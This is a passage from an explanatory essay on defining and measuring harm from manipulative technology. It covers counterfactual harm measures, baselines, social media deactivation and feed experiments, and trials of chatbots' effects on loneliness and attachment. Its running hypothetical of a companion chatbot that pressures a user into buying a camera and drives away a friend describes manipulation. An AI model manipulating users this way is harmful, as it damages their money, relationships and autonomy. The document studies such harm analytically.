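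Researchers can get a single figure by adding an assumption. If each person's outcome with C is independent of their outcome without it, C harms 25% of people (0.5 × 0.5). If C never harms anyone, the figure is zero, but that assumes what the researchers are trying to find out. Giving the same people both versions in turn would not help much with manipulation, because the effects of the first version can last into the second period. For example, someone who buys a camera in March still owns it in April.

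### Whether harm should outweigh benefit

Richens and colleagues want decision-makers to give harm extra weight. They subtract $\lambda h$ from utility, where $\lambda$ is how strongly the decision-maker is averse to harm. With $\lambda = 1$, harm counts twice as much as benefit. Chatbot B then scores 0.3 − (2 × 0.2) = −0.1. An evaluator would therefore ban it, and 1,000 more people would stay in debt.

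Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, object to this kind of result. They write that when the outcome is death, such a policy will in general let more people die than a policy that looks only at outcomes. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided" because it relies on outcomes that nobody can observe. But putting extra weight on harm sometimes reduces the average benefit very little. In a model of doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found a lower dose that cut harm by 90% and reduced the average improvement by only 2%.

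The statisticians Gelman and Mikhaeil criticized the approach with an example based on Russian roulette. One gun kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. A rule that gives a life saved by choosing the second gun half as much weight as a life lost by choosing it can recommend the first gun, which is absurd. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) applies the same numbers to a judge who can release people before trial or demand cash bail. Bail lowers the share who are rearrested from 1/6 to 1/7. If each person's outcome under bail is independent of their outcome under release, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14% of people and causes one for about 12%. A judge who thinks the state is more responsible for the harm it causes than for the harm it fails to prevent could reasonably refuse bail. The paper also proves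 that such preferences are coherent, provided they are defined over what would have happened under each option as well as what did happen.

Chatbot B could be compared with either case. A user who doesn't know which group they belong to should prefer B to no chatbot, because B raises their chance of clearing the debt from 50% to 60%. A regulator may still hold the company responsible for the 2,000 debts B caused, and doubt that clearing 3,000 others makes up for them.

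Even a regulator who accepts the extra weight can't calculate the score exactly, because it depends on the fraction harmed, which the regulator can't know exactly. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit on harm to be safe. For chatbot A that limit is 40%, so with $\lambda = 1$ its score would be 0.1 − 0.4, or −0.3. The regulator would then ban chatbot A even though it harms nobody.

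### Judging outcomes against a default utility

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that serves as the standard for a person in a given situation. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if taking it, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. Robin has no claim to golf clubs, so his default is having none. If he were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season, his default would be getting one. By this standard, a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States but not in much of Europe.

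In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same three researchers measure the amount as

$$\max\big(0,\ \min(d,\,u(o'))-u(o)\big)$$

where $u(o)$ is the utility of the actual outcome, $u(o')$ is the utility of the better outcome under the alternative, and $d$ is the default. If there are several alternatives, the largest result counts. The "min" keeps people from being blamed for what they could not have done. Suppose custom calls for a 20-dollar tip, and a diner who has only five dollars in cash leaves one. The harm is four dollars' worth, since 20 was never possible.

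Preemption is less of a problem for this definition, because the test for causation lets the evaluator hold other facts fixed as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, so if the evaluator holds that fixed and removes the heart attack, he lives. Likewise, if the evaluator removes the video app but keeps the rival app closed, as it was that evening, the user goes to bed.

Richens and colleagues find that treatment 1 harms nobody, but Beckers and colleagues find that it harms 16% of patients. Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and count treatment 2 among the alternatives, and treatment 2 would have saved four in five of the 20% who die under treatment 1. They put the harm from treatment 2 at 20%, because the drug itself killed everyone who died. Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens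 and colleagues reply that the default depends on the question. Trials compare a drug with a placebo, but if a doctor neglects a duty to give treatment 1, the right comparison is with giving it.

The same disagreement would arise over chatbot A. B gets 3,000 people out of debt who would otherwise stay in it, and A gets only 1,000 out, so at least 2,000 people remain in debt with A who would have got out with B. If being out of debt is the default and the company could have offered B, then A harmed those people. That conclusion seems too harsh for a free budgeting tool, though perhaps not for a paid debt adviser.

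Richens and colleagues also think that letting evaluators hold facts fixed leads to false accusations of harm. For example, a soldier might be drowning within range of two snipers. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper shoots the soldier, who would have died either way. But if the evaluator holds fixed that the first sniper never fired, a rescue would have worked, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier.

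### Baselines available in practice

Both accounts leave the evaluator to choose the default against which harm is measured. A company has an obvious incentive to choose what it already does, because any action causes zero harm when compared with itself. If a platform calls its current feed the industry norm and uses that as the default, it will find no harm, whatever the feed does.

The table applies six other baselines to the user who stopped watching at midnight and the user who bought the camera and dropped an old friend. The details of what each user would have done are invented. The table counts the price of the camera as a loss because the user didn't need one, and it assumes the friendship was worth keeping.

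| Baseline | Video app: when the user would have stopped | Chatbot: what the user would have done |
|---|---|---|
| User's earlier state | 11.00, the usual bedtime before installing the app. **Lost 60 minutes** | Still had the money and the friend. **Lost both** |
| No platform | Midnight, after two hours of television. **Lost nothing** | Bought a camera at half the price and kept the friend. **Lost half a month's pay and the friend** |
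| Chronological or random feed | 10.45, out of boredom. **Lost 75 minutes** | Ignored products suggested at random and kept the friend. **Lost a month's pay and the friend** |
| Competitor's product | 12.30. **Gained 30 minutes** | Bought the same camera and dropped the friend. **Lost nothing** |
| Static information page | 10.15, after reading a list of titles. **Lost 105 minutes** | Read reviews, bought the same camera and kept the friend. **Lost the friend** |
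| Non-manipulative version | 11.15, after the app asked whether to go on. **Lost 45 minutes** | Kept the money after an honest talk but still dropped the friend. **Lost a month's pay** |

A person's earlier state is the easiest baseline to use, since it needs only measurements before and after they use the software, but it is also the least reliable. People change jobs, have children and fall out with friends whether or not they use an app, and many changes that software does cause are welcome. Estimates of "natural shifts" are meant to correct for the changes that would have happened anyway.

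Comparing how people fare with and without the platform comes closest to the plain comparative account, and researchers do this when they pay people to deactivate their accounts. The result depends heavily on what people do instead, and it combines all of the product's effects. If the camera buyer was lonely and the chatbot was good company, that benefit may outweigh the loss of the friend, making the total effect positive even though the chatbot manipulated the buyer. Someone deciding whether to install an app may want this total, but someone asking whether the app manipulates people needs a narrower comparison.

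Comparing with a chronological or random feed keeps the platform the same and changes only the ranking. When Facebook and Instagram tried roughly chronological feeds, people spent less time on them, so the midnight user would plausibly have stopped earlier. But neither feed is neutral, because a chronological feed favours accounts that post often, and a random feed still depends on which posts the platform chose to draw from. Stopping earlier out of boredom also isn't clearly a gain if the user would have enjoyed the videos in the usual feed. Chatbots have no close equivalent, and one that suggests random products would be a strange baseline.

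A competitor's product is a sensible baseline for a consumer choosing between two apps, but a poor one for a regulator because it brings back the problem of preemption. If every companion chatbot would have sold the user a camera, then by this measure none of them did any harm. Each product also appears less harmful as the industry gets worse.

Akbulut and colleagues used information cards as a control because a static page gives people information without a conversation. In the second case, comparison with such a page suggests that the user would have chosen the camera from the facts alone, but broke with the friend because of the conversations. It can't show that manipulation was responsible, because an honest conversation also differs from a page. Someone who patiently answers questions may persuade more people to buy a camera than a list of specifications does. For the video app, a static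 page removes autoplay, the ranking and most of the enjoyment all at once.

The best comparison for testing a claim that manipulation caused the harm is a non-manipulative version of the same system. The company keeps the same videos or language model and removes only the manipulation, such as the pressure applied whenever the user hesitates over the camera. What has to be removed depends on which definition of manipulation the evaluator uses. An evaluator who follows Barnhill would remove the appeals that usually lead people into bad decisions, while one who follows Klenk would have to change how the system chooses its messages, even if many of the messages stayed the same.

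Comparing totals can also hide what the manipulative part did. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) divides an effect into a direct part and a part that works through an intermediate step. It describes a population in which the direct part harms one half and the indirect part harms the other, but nobody ends up worse off because the other part makes up for the harm in each case. A companion chatbot could work like this if its company helps some users as much as the resulting loss of friends harms them. As with total harm, Yan and colleagues can only put bounds on the harm from each part, even with data from a randomised trial.

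The default-utility account also allows the user's own plan as a standard. The midnight user meant to stop at ten past ten, but none of the products in the table would have led them to stop then. If the company could only have offered the non-manipulative version, the formula gives a harm of 45 minutes' sleep. If it could also have offered the static page, the harm is 105 minutes, although hardly anyone would install a video app that showed a list of titles.

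## Harm to well-being and other interests: experiments on social media feeds

Losing an hour of sleep harms someone scrolling at midnight only if sleep is part of what makes their life go well. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg used this idea in *Harm to Others* (1984), where he defined harming people as setting back their interests. People have an interest in anything they have a stake in, and some interests, such as health, emotional stability, friendships and enough money to live on, matter to almost any plan a person could have. Feinberg distinguished harms from mere hurts, such as an insult or a dull evening. In his view, these unpleasant experiences harm someone only if they are severe or lasting enough to damage one of that person's interests.

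### Theories of well-being and their instruments

Philosophers usually sort theories of what makes a life go well into three families. Hedonists judge a life by its pleasant experience and the absence of suffering. Desire theorists judge it by how far the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that some goods, such as health, knowledge and friendship, benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

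All of them would count severe depression as a loss, but they can disagree about the midnight user. A hedonist might call the evening a success if the videos were fun and the next day wasn't too miserable. A desire theorist's answer would depend on how much weight the plan to stop deserves. A list theorist who includes health would count the lost sleep against the app even if the user enjoyed the videos.

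These disagreements affect what an evaluator should measure.

| Theory | Instruments it favours | Main weakness for judging feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant experience | Reports of mood at the moment, by text message or inside the feed | They miss losses that people don't feel at the time |
| Satisfied desires | Ratings of life satisfaction, which let people apply their own standards | A feed that changes the standards also changes the rating |
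| List of goods | Sleep, money, time with friends, knowledge of the news, diagnoses | Someone has to choose the list and weigh its items |

Clinical questionnaires draw on more than one theory of well-being. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the WHO-5 index, which asks how often in the past two weeks a person has felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up rested, and found daily life interesting. The question about waking up rested might detect harm to the midnight user that a question about mood at eleven in the evening would miss.

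### Paying people to leave

Researchers can measure a platform's effects on people most directly by paying some of them to stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of American users to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their scores on a well-being index rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, and they still used Facebook much less after the payments ended.

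Allcott and colleagues also texted participants to ask how happy or lonely they felt at that moment. Those answers improved too, but by too little to distinguish from chance. So the evidence against Facebook is stronger for someone who trusts people's summaries of the past month than for a hedonist who trusts only their reports of how they feel in the moment.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and much larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, under an agreement that gave the academics the final say over the analysis. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest $25 to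 stay away for the first week only. Everyone therefore knew the study was about leaving the platform, and the results measure the effect of five extra weeks away.

At the end of the experiment, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. On an index of the three answers, people who left Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the comparison group, and people who left Instagram scored 0.041 better. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. After the researchers corrected for testing 61 outcomes, the Instagram result missed the significance threshold they had set in advance.

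Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of the index to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Seven earlier experiments gave a weighted average effect of 0.11, but most had small samples. The largest effect, 0.47, came from a trial of 140 people.

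### Whether the effects are too small to matter

The effect of closing an account, 0.06, is small, but it is more than a fifth of the average benefit of psychological treatments such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy, which Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues put at 0.27.

The effects on some people may also be larger than the average. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111, and the estimates for every other group were less than half that. This fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the comparison was not planned in advance, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. People over 35 gained the most from leaving Facebook.

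Some other influences on well-being look much larger. In the World Happiness Report (2026), the gain in life satisfaction associated with moving from a low to a high sense of belonging at school, among girls in the UK and Ireland, is four times the gain associated with moving from high to low social media use. In a sample of 47 countries, the ratio is six to one. But these are correlations, and a girl who feels left out at school may turn to her phone because of it. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual correlational methods to their own participants, the estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

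Substitution is another reason to interpret a small effect cautiously. The researchers tracked app use on some participants' phones. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its app but only 9 fewer minutes on all apps together. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on its app but moved all of that time to other apps. The Instagram result therefore compares Instagram with TikTok, YouTube, web browsing and whatever else people used instead. If those apps do as much harm as Instagram, the trial will show no effect because of preemption.

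Participants also knew they had left, and may have felt better because they expected to. Having the comparison group leave for a week should reduce this problem but can't remove it. The problem is much worse in studies without a random comparison group. For example, *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (2025) asked volunteers to cut back for a week, and Powers Health's *One week less on social media linked to better mental health* (2025) points out that they may have expected to improve. The volunteers reported no change in loneliness, and one of the researchers, the psychiatrist John Torous, warned that "the variance was just so tremendous" that the averages give an incomplete picture.

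The people who agree to leave Facebook are also not typical users. Meta invited 10.6 million users to the 2020 experiment, and fewer than one in 500 of them were in the main analysis. Everyone in that analysis had been willing to leave for $25 a week, which excludes anyone who would miss Facebook badly. It also excludes people who can't imagine stopping, who may be the ones Facebook harms most, so the estimate of harm could be too high or too low.

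Five weeks may also be too short for a person to recover from ten years of comparing themselves with strangers, or to feel the effects of losing touch with a group of friends. CSMaP's *Testing the casual impact of social media reduction around the globe* describes an ongoing trial in 23 countries, with more than 8,000 people expected. It will test whether the American results hold elsewhere, but participants are asked to cut back for only two weeks.

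### What else disappears with the platform

Even a perfect deactivation experiment would provide little evidence about manipulation, because someone who leaves Facebook loses the ranking algorithm along with friends' photographs, event invitations, advertisements and the habit of checking the phone. Allcott and Gentzkow (2024), in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, report from the same experiment that people who left Facebook knew less about general news. On a list theory that includes knowledge, this is a harm from leaving, which the emotional-state index does not measure.

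A trial in which people leave a platform cannot distinguish the effect of manipulative ranking from the platform's other effects. Suppose manipulative ranking lowers well-being by 0.16 standard deviations and contact with friends raises it by 0.10. Leaving would then improve well-being by 0.06. The trial would show the same improvement if the ranking did no harm and advertisements lowered well-being instead by making people feel poor.

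Facebook's early history suggests that a platform can harm people even without any ranking. The company opened its site to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched the opening dates at 775 colleges with seventeen rounds of a national survey of students' health. They used difference-in-differences. Suppose an index of poor mental health rises by 0.10 at a college that has just got Facebook, and by 0.02 over the same months at a college that is still waiting. The extra 0.08 is the estimated effect of Facebook, assuming that the two colleges would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

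Poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook arrived. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to the share of students with depression, as measured by a standard clinical questionnaire, rising from 25% to 27%. The effect was largest among students whose age, sex and similar traits put them at higher risk. In that group, diagnoses of depression and the use of antidepressants and psychotherapy rose too. These measures were also self-reported, but students are less likely to be mistaken about a prescription than about their mood.

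At the time, the site had profiles and friend lists but no feed, so it had no posts to rank. Braghieri and colleagues think the cause was that students compared themselves unfavourably with other students. The effects were larger for students who lived off campus, had less money or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook also changed how much students thought their classmates drank. A student who feels worse after seeing photographs of a party has had an interest set back, but it is hard to say who manipulated that student.

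Dean Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, doubts that the arrival of Facebook caused the decline. Eckles, who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, notes that Facebook opened first at Harvard and similar universities and reached many community colleges last. Students in the first group already had worse mental health before Facebook existed, by about as much as the effect the study reports. Groups that start so far apart may well change at different rates. The result is no longer statistically significant if either the first or the last group of colleges is left out. Leaving out the first group lowers the estimate from 0.085 to 0.059, with a standard error of 0.040.

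Braghieri and colleagues replied that removing the first group could understate the effect, because its students had used Facebook longest and the harm seemed to grow with time. Eckles accepted that this might matter for estimating the average effect, but did not accept that it made the comparison between Harvard and a community college more reliable. He seems right, because if students at the first colleges were already at higher risk, their mental health might have worsened faster even without Facebook.

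The college study still has one advantage over every deactivation experiment. It can capture harm to a whole community, because nearly everyone at a college joined Facebook at about the same time. Deactivation experiments pay scattered individuals to leave, but their friends stay, and the parties and conversations organised there go on without them. These experiments would therefore miss any harm that a platform could do to a community and that nobody can escape by leaving alone.

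### Changing the ranking and keeping the platform

Researchers can isolate the algorithm's effect by leaving people on the platform and changing only which posts they see or the order they see them in. This also makes it easier to keep participants from guessing what changed.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, so some users switched feeds and others kept the one they had. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted some political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching to the chronological feed had no statistically significant effect on either.

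Well-being did not change significantly when people switched the algorithm off or on. Among those who switched it off, the figures imply that any improvement was probably no larger than about 0.03 standard deviations, half the benefit of leaving Facebook. Far fewer people switched it on, so the result for them is less certain. The best estimate is a loss of 0.033 standard deviations, but a loss of 0.10 would still fit the data. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the algorithm makes new users noticeably less satisfied with their lives.

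The political results suggest why turning an algorithm off may not undo its effects. People who moved to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. Others who turned the algorithm off kept the accounts they had already followed, so they still saw those accounts' posts. After seven weeks on the algorithm, a user's chronological feed would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than that of a similar user who had never switched. So switching long-time users of the algorithm to a chronological feed is a poor way to measure what they would be like if they had never used it. Gauthier and colleagues add that people who choose the chronological feed may differ in personality from those who accept the default, which could also explain part of the asymmetry between turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

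A more targeted experiment by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024; final version published in *Science* in 2025), *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, varied exposure to one kind of post. They built a browser extension that intercepted the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans before they appeared on screen. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and adding them for others. Each of these groups had its own comparison group with an unchanged feed.

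On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, while those who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder. Three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their time on X, so expectations probably don't explain the difference.

Warmth towards the other party may be good for a democracy, but it isn't obviously one of the user's own interests. The results on mood are more directly relevant to those interests. People reported how they felt in short surveys inside the feed, placed where a hostile post was or would have been. Pushing hostile posts down the feed reduced anger by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by almost 4, and adding extra ones raised both by similar amounts. Calm and excitement did not change. When people reported their emotions over the whole week in a survey after the experiment, the differences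 were too small to detect.

Feinberg would probably call those moments of anger hurts rather than harms, but a hedonist would count them as harms however brief they were. Participants had been seeing roughly 17 hostile posts a day, so the moments could add up, but Piccardi and colleagues did not measure how long the anger lasted each time. The anger may also have been justified. On Noggle's account, an emotion that fits the situation is not a sign of manipulation, and some posts about political violence ought to make people angry.

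The extension removed about nine in ten of the hostile posts, including many that users would have seen in any feed, so this result does not isolate the harm done by X's algorithm. To estimate that harm, researchers would need to know how many of those posts the ranking had added. Gauthier and colleagues found that political posts made up 50% of the algorithmic feed and 47% of the chronological one, which suggests that the algorithm adds only a small part of the political posts people see. It may add more of the hostility, since an audit by Smitha Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking amplified angry political posts.

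### Six months of altered feeds

A week may be too short for a change in the feed to affect anyone's life. Stray and colleagues ran their experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit for about six months around the 2024 presidential election. They assigned 9,386 people to an unchanged feed or to one of five alternatives. Two of the alternatives ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. Of the other three, one added news, one added posts expected to appeal to both parties, and one added posts that defied political stereotypes.

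Taken together, the five alternatives reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. They changed well-being on the WHO-5 index by −0.003, with a standard error of 0.019, so a benefit above about 0.03 or a loss beyond 0.04 is unlikely. If the usual ranking were doing serious damage that any of these alternatives could repair, six months seems long enough for some improvement to show.

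But the participants had very little exposure to the changed feeds. The extension worked only on computers, where they spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms. More than half of them said they used social media for over 90 minutes a day, so most of what they saw was ranked as usual. Nobody knows whether the effect on well-being grows in proportion to time, but if it does, an effect too small to detect at eight and a half minutes a day could be about ten times as large at 90.

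Stray and colleagues also expect a change to have a larger effect if a platform makes it for everyone, because friends would share calmer posts, and politicians and journalists would have less reason to write angry ones. Experiments that use a browser extension can't measure this, because they change only the participants' feeds. Experiments that pay individuals to leave a platform have the same limitation.

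Participants also answered questions about whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. The new feeds lowered their combined score by 0.038 standard deviations. The score fell most with the feed that added news (0.068) and the feed that challenged stereotypes (0.064). Bad news may be unpleasant, or the new posts may have replaced others that people valued. Participants who saw more news did no better on a quiz about it, so there was no measured gain in knowledge that, for a list theorist, could make up for some of the discomfort.

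None of these experiments removed manipulation as such. Piccardi and colleagues sorted posts by political hostility, so a sincere, well-argued attack on the other party could score highly. Stray and colleagues came closer with one of their five feeds, which pushed down outrage and fearmongering. An experimenter who follows Barnhill could have a model flag posts that exploit guilt, flattery or false urgency, push only those down, and ask participants about sleep, spending and mood some months later. Testing Klenk's account would require changing how the ranker learns, which is possible only with access to the platform's training process.

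## Harm to well-being and other interests: trials of chatbots

Experiments on feeds usually take away something that people already use. In most trials of chatbots, researchers instead give people a chatbot and ask them to talk to it regularly. This lets the researchers randomly assign different versions, but few participants resemble a user who confides in a chatbot most nights for two months. Participants who chat for five minutes because the study requires it may stop the day it ends.

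### The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which 981 people completed. The researchers gave each participant a ChatGPT account and told them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text only, a voice with a distant, professional manner, or a voice with a more engaging personality. They also randomly assigned them to personal prompts (such as reflecting on a treasured memory), practical prompts (such as learning to budget), or topics of their own choice. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

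Questionnaires measured four outcomes:

- Loneliness, scored from 1 to 4, with eight items such as "I lack companionship".
- Socialising with people, scored from 0 to 5, with six items such as how many friends a person sees or hears from at least once a month.
- Emotional dependence on the chatbot, scored from 1 to 5, with nine items based on a scale of emotional dependence on other people.
- Problematic use, scored from 1 to 5, with items about compulsive or unhealthy use.

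The socialising scale measures the size of a person's social circle more than the time they spend with the people in it. Someone who stops spending three evenings a week with a friend but still hears from that friend every month might keep the same score.

Participants ended the month less lonely on average, and they also socialised less. No group went without a chatbot, so the trial can't show that the chatbot caused either change. People who sign up for a study during a lonely spell may feel better a month later anyway. A further 1,558 people enrolled but did not finish, and if those who felt worse were more likely to quit, the averages are too favourable.

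*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trial alongside data from ordinary ChatGPT users. In the first analysis, people assigned to either voice version were less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text, after adjusting for how long each person had used the chatbot. That adjustment can bias the comparison because the assigned version can affect how long people use the chatbot. If an engaging voice draws lonely people into long conversations and text does not, people who spent equal time with the two versions will differ in other ways, and random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable. The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

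People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Phang and colleagues split participants into ten groups by total time spent using the chatbot. The heaviest users socialised less by the end, and their scores for dependence and problematic use rose. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, think distress more likely led people to the chatbot than resulted from using it.

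They imagine a participant, Jonny, whose loneliness score falls from 32, the highest possible, to 22. He is still lonelier than most people at the end, so if he used the chatbot a lot, his use could look harmful even though he got better. The example is less damaging than it seems because the researchers adjusted for starting scores, so they were mostly comparing Jonny with others who began equally lonely. But the adjustment doesn't account for events during the month. If someone's relationship ended in the second week, the break-up could explain both the loneliness and the long conversations.

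Ophir and colleagues also point out that participants averaged only 5.32 minutes a day, and that even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. They doubt that so little conversation could make anyone dependent. For the same reason, the trial can't show that chatbots are safe for people who talk to them for hours.

A small number of people account for much of the emotional use of chatbots. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, looking for signs such as seeking support or expressing affection. For most of these signs, most users showed the sign in hardly any of their conversations, but a few showed it in more than half. A trial of 981 ordinary people would include too few such users to affect its averages.

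### Following users for a year

Longer studies include more of the use that people worry about, but they observe use instead of assigning it. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People whose social use of chatbots increased went on to report more emotional isolation, which the researchers measured with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, their explanation is that easy conversations with AI crowd out more rewarding ones with people.

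In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation on users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. They surveyed 1,182 users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users in the first survey tended to still be heavy users in the second, and those who were heavy users in the second reported lower well-being and less time with people in person.

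The links are small. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity of chatbot use scored 0.17 standard deviations lower on time with people. Each additional standard deviation of that time was associated with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives a loss in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations through reduced contact. Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't show that it fell after chatbot use rose. Losing 63% of participants is also a problem because heavier users and happier people were both less likely to return, though the researchers corrected for the differences they could measure.

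Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found no direct link between amount of use and loneliness. Neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use predicted loneliness better. This suggests that hours of use alone are a poor proxy for harm.

### Relief that may not last

The clearest benefits appear in studies that measure loneliness immediately after a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. Over a week of use, people felt less lonely after each conversation. They underestimated how much the companion would help.

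Talking to a chatbot can make a person feel less lonely after each conversation without making them less lonely over a month. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or to word games. After 21 days, they found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more human reported a greater influence on their dealings with family and friends, but this is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign how human people thought the chatbot was.

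Another experiment, by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues, compared daily use of a supportive chatbot with texting a randomly chosen human peer. Texting the peer reduced loneliness more, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. This need not contradict De Freitas and colleagues, because a single chat with a stranger may be no better than one with a chatbot, even if texting the same person for many days is better because they become an acquaintance.

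### When liking and wanting come apart

People usually want what they enjoy, but in addiction they can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with chatbots that behave like friends.

The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers that represents a trait in a model's internal calculations. Adding the vector made the model more relationship-seeking, so it joked, displayed emotion, confided in users and claimed to have had experiences. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers set the vector's strength with a multiplier from −1 to +1. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different strengths and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half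 the participants discussed emotional and personal subjects, and the others debated politics.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. As a measure of attachment, participants also reported each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. The relationship-seeking models produced about 6 points more sadness over the month, and this gap widened. These models also made people more interested in having an AI companion in future. Moderately friendly models had the strongest effects, while the friendliest put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to the level of friendliness with the greatest effect.

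The researchers then sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. In 23% of cases, wanting rose while liking fell, which they treat as a sign of dependency forming. For every 23 people assigned to a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. The difference was one person in 11 between relationship-seeking models in emotional conversations and cold models in political ones.

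"Dependency" may be too strong for many of these people. Everyone fell into one of the four combinations, so small changes could put someone in this one. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model, and people can be sad about losing something without depending on it. But the difference between the assigned groups is evidence that friendliness caused some of the pattern.

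Using a relationship-seeking model for four weeks had no detectable effect on emotional health. The estimate was zero, and a change of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely. Participants who talked about emotional subjects ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who debated politics. Kirk and colleagues also had results from 1,506 people who had talked to the model only once. Compared with them, the political group was better off and the emotional group was about the same, although people were not randomly assigned to the two studies. These results suggest that the emotional conversations did not provide a benefit that the political ones did. Whether that counts as harm depends on which outcome is treated as the default for comparison.

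The choice of comparison and the length of the study explain much of the disagreement about chatbots and well-being:

| Study | Compared with | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | YouTube videos | Immediately after use | Less loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | 21 days | No significant effect on social health |
| beSpacific, on Li and colleagues | A human peer | Repeated daily use | The peer did more for loneliness |
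| Fang and colleagues | Other versions of the chatbot | 4 weeks | No significant effects |
| Kirk and colleagues | A colder version | 4 weeks | More attachment, no detectable effect on emotional health |
| *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* | Less use, not assigned by chance | 12 months | More emotional isolation, no significant loss of connection |
| Zhang and colleagues | Less use, not assigned by chance | 12 months | Slightly lower well-being |

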